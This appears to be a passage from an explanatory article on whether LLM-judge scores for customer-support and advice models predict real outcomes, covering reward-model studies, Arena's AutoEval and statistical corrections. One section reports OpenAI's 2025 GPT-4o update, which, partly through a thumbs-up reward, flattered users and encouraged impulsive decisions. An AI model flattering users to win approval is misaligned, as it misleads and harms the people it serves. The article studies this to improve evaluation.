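Support studies rarely publish both judge scores and later results. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting-software company Intuit, comes close to doing so for business advice. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to recommend one action that would raise a business's gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the reward by checking the advice against ten criteria, such as whether it cited a specific number and acknowledged the main risk. Advice that would seriously harm the business scored zero.

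The researchers then estimated, without using the judge, whether the recommended actions tend to work. Another language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions. Past records showed which businesses had taken each action and how their profit changed over the following year. For each past business i and each action, the researchers calculated

$$\phi_i = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \frac{A_i}{\hat e}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1) - \frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat e}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_0)$$

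Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted profit growth with and without the action, and ê is the estimated probability that a similar business would take it. A_i is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if not, and Y_i is the growth that followed. Suppose the model predicts 6% growth with a price rise and 4% without one, a difference of 2 points. The business had a 50% chance of raising prices, did so, and grew by 7%. That is 1 point above the prediction, so the formula adds 1/0.5, or 2 points, to the predicted difference, for an estimated effect of 4 points. The average of these estimates is right if either the growth predictions or the probabilities are right. Each new recommendation then received the average estimated effect of its action among businesses with a similar probability of taking it.

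| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated effect on profit growth | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

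The judge ranked the untrained Qwen model last, but it came second on estimated profit. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, came third in the judge's ranking and last on profit. The two rankings of the six models have a correlation of only 0.26. Without the model trained to score well with this judge, the correlation is −0.30, though five models are far too few to conclude that higher rankings from the judge go with lower profit. Ben Shoham and colleagues think the judge rewarded well-presented advice, while the profit estimate depends only on the action.

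But training on the judge's scores also raised the estimated effect by 34%, from 0.0170 to 0.0228. So a judge can rank different models badly and still give a useful reward for improving one of them, at least when its rubric includes a check for serious harm.

The profit figures have their own weaknesses. No business in the test followed the advice, so the estimates describe what happened to businesses that chose similar actions themselves. If well-run businesses choose certain actions more often, and the records don't fully capture how well run they are, those actions will look better than they are. The estimates also leave out any advice that matched none of the 60 actions. For these reasons, Ben Shoham and colleagues recommend using both measures together.

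### When customers' approval misleads

Customers' immediate reactions, which could be used instead of a judge's verdicts, are also only a stand-in for the outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

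OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it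 had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it describes the role of the thumbs-up data as likely rather than proven. It is still a useful warning for the shop, because Answer B would get many thumbs-up ratings from customers who had just read it. Only a measure taken after the promised refund date would show the harm.

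### Why judges can rank models well and still mislabel pairs

Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, has published results that look much more favourable to automatic judging. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of these votes to estimate a new model's rank before enough people have voted. Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released afterwards. The correlation between the automatic ranking and the later human ranking was above 0.98.

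AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15. Within 5 points, even the human votes didn't show which model was better. If Arena's points follow the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means the better model wins only 51.4% of votes. AutoEval can therefore detect a very small average difference, although on many single pairs the choice is close to a coin toss.

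A judge can rank two models correctly while mislabelling many individual pairs of answers, because random errors average out over many prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to 55% of 10,000 prompts, and a judge labels each pair correctly only 60% of the time, with random errors. The better model will win about 51% of the judge's verdicts (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4). Chance moves that figure by only about half a point, so the judge will put the models in the right order 98% of the time. Yet 4,000 of its 10,000 labels are wrong, and a developer who trained a policy on them would be training it to prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

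*Dear Algo* (2026), a study of search and recommendation, also points out that a strong correlation between systems doesn't show what an individual score means or where to set a threshold for accepting one. AutoEval's target is also a human vote, given soon after reading, so its results support the link between judge and rater but don't show whether the voter was better off a week later.

### Testing labels on customers

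The shop can test the remaining link with an experiment that randomly gives some customers the kind of answer the jury chose and others the kind it rejected:

1. Take pairs the jury has labelled and keep those in which both answers follow the shop's rules. An experiment shouldn't give customers false promises.
2. Pick one difference to test. For late returns, this could be the kind refusal that suggests selling the kettle (Answer C) against the two-sentence refusal (Answer A).
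3. When a suitable message arrives, choose at random which kind the assistant sends. Keep returning customers in the same group.
4. Decide on the outcome in advance, such as no further contact about the problem within 14 days.
5. Compare everyone in the two groups, including customers who never replied.

Each customer receives only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether the label on a particular pair was right. It estimates whether that kind of label points in the right direction on average. The number of conversations needed in each group is about

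$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 71% to 73%, roughly the lead Intercom reports for Apex, each group needs about 7,900 conversations. Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so it could collect enough in under two hours. A shop with 1,000 suitable conversations a month would need 16 months. But a rise from 71% to 81% would require only about 280 conversations per group, so a small shop should test the differences it expects to matter most.

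Companies already run similar tests on whole models. OpenAI describes how Intercom first tries a new model on transcripts of past conversations, then compares resolution rates and satisfaction in a live trial. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) calls agreement between judges and people necessary but not sufficient, and reports a five-week trial with tens of millions of members of a video service. Showing explanations that had passed the judge's checks raised the number of sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial shows that explanations helped but doesn't show whether the judge had picked the most helpful ones.

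A developer who checks a jury's choices against several such experiments also needs a baseline. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studied judges that predict which of two web pages will win a trial. In published collections of trials, the changed page usually wins, so a judge that always prefers it picks the winner about 75% to 85% of the time, even though its choices don't help the developer distinguish good changes from bad ones. The shop should check whether its jury predicts outcomes better than a simple rule such as "the longer answer wins".

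### Correcting many labels with a few outcomes

Outcomes are expensive to collect, but a small sample can correct an average based on many judge verdicts. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 conversations and concludes that 80% of the problems were solved. The shop then investigates another 500, by checking refunds and calling customers, and finds that 71% were solved. The judge had said 79% for those 500, so it overstates the rate by 8 points, and the corrected estimate for the whole set is 72%. In symbols,

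$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

where s̃ is the judge's verdict (1 for solved, 0 for not), s is the true outcome, N is the number of conversations that only the judge has assessed, and n is the number the shop has investigated. The result is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, provided that the shop picks the 500 at random.

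Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much work this can save. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, each true outcome is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

outcomes without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the judge was wrong on 20% of the 500 conversations, calling 14% solved that weren't and missing 6% that were. The correlation is then 0.48. Even with all 10,000 judge verdicts, the 500 investigations are worth only about 640.

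Their main result is a limit on these savings. If the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most about one half, so however many verdicts the judge gives, it can at best halve the number of true labels needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. For a shop, the limit would apply if the judge were no better than the assistant at knowing what would solve a customer's problem.

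Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate guarantees little. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's success rate by up to 15 points. It could overstate one model's rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so only a difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the correct ranking. To rank two models 2 points apart without further assumptions, the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time for each model.

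Such errors can reverse a ranking. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it counts a correct answer as a mistake whenever its own answer is wrong. If the models it marks also get right everything the judge gets right, the best model gets the lowest score.

The correction therefore has to be measured separately for each version of the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that an adjustment that works for one model may not work for another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which 65% of a new version's answers are good, a real gain of 2 points. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, perhaps because the style is less familiar, the new version's score drops by about 2 points, and the judge reports a loss of 0.25 points instead of a gain.

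All of this corrects an average, but preference training needs the right label on each pair. A small sample of outcomes can also show which features mislead the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation, but a few trusted labels can test an assumption about that bias. If the 500 investigated conversations showed that warm answers led to more repeat contacts than other answers with the same judge score, the shop would know to recheck the labels that favoured warm answers.

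### Outcomes that reward breaking the rules

A developer could reasonably object that outcomes are a poor basis for training. They are known only weeks later, and most of their variation comes from things the assistant doesn't control, such as a lost parcel. They can also reward the wrong answer. If the shop's staff honour the forbidden refund to avoid an argument, Answer B scores best on every measure, because the customer with the kettle gets the money, doesn't write again, gives the shop five stars and later buys from it again.

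Because outcomes are delayed and noisy, the shop should use them for occasional checks instead of for every label. Outcome data also won't teach an assistant to follow a limit that customers dislike, so the shop should apply its rules first and use outcomes only to choose between answers that comply. Ben Shoham and colleagues' reward works this way, since harmful advice scores zero however good the rest of it is. Here a program can reject any promise of a late refund, and the experiment can then test whether customers do better after Answer A or Answer C. Outcome data may also show whether the 30-day limit itself drives customers away, but the shop's managers would have to decide whether to change it.

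Judges also have advantages over measuring customer outcomes. They can compare two answers to the same message before any customer sees either, which matters most when one of them could do harm. They can check answers against a written rule, point to the sentence that breaks it, and label thousands of pairs in an afternoon. They can also assess requests that come up only a few times a year, too rarely for the shop to ever run an experiment on them.
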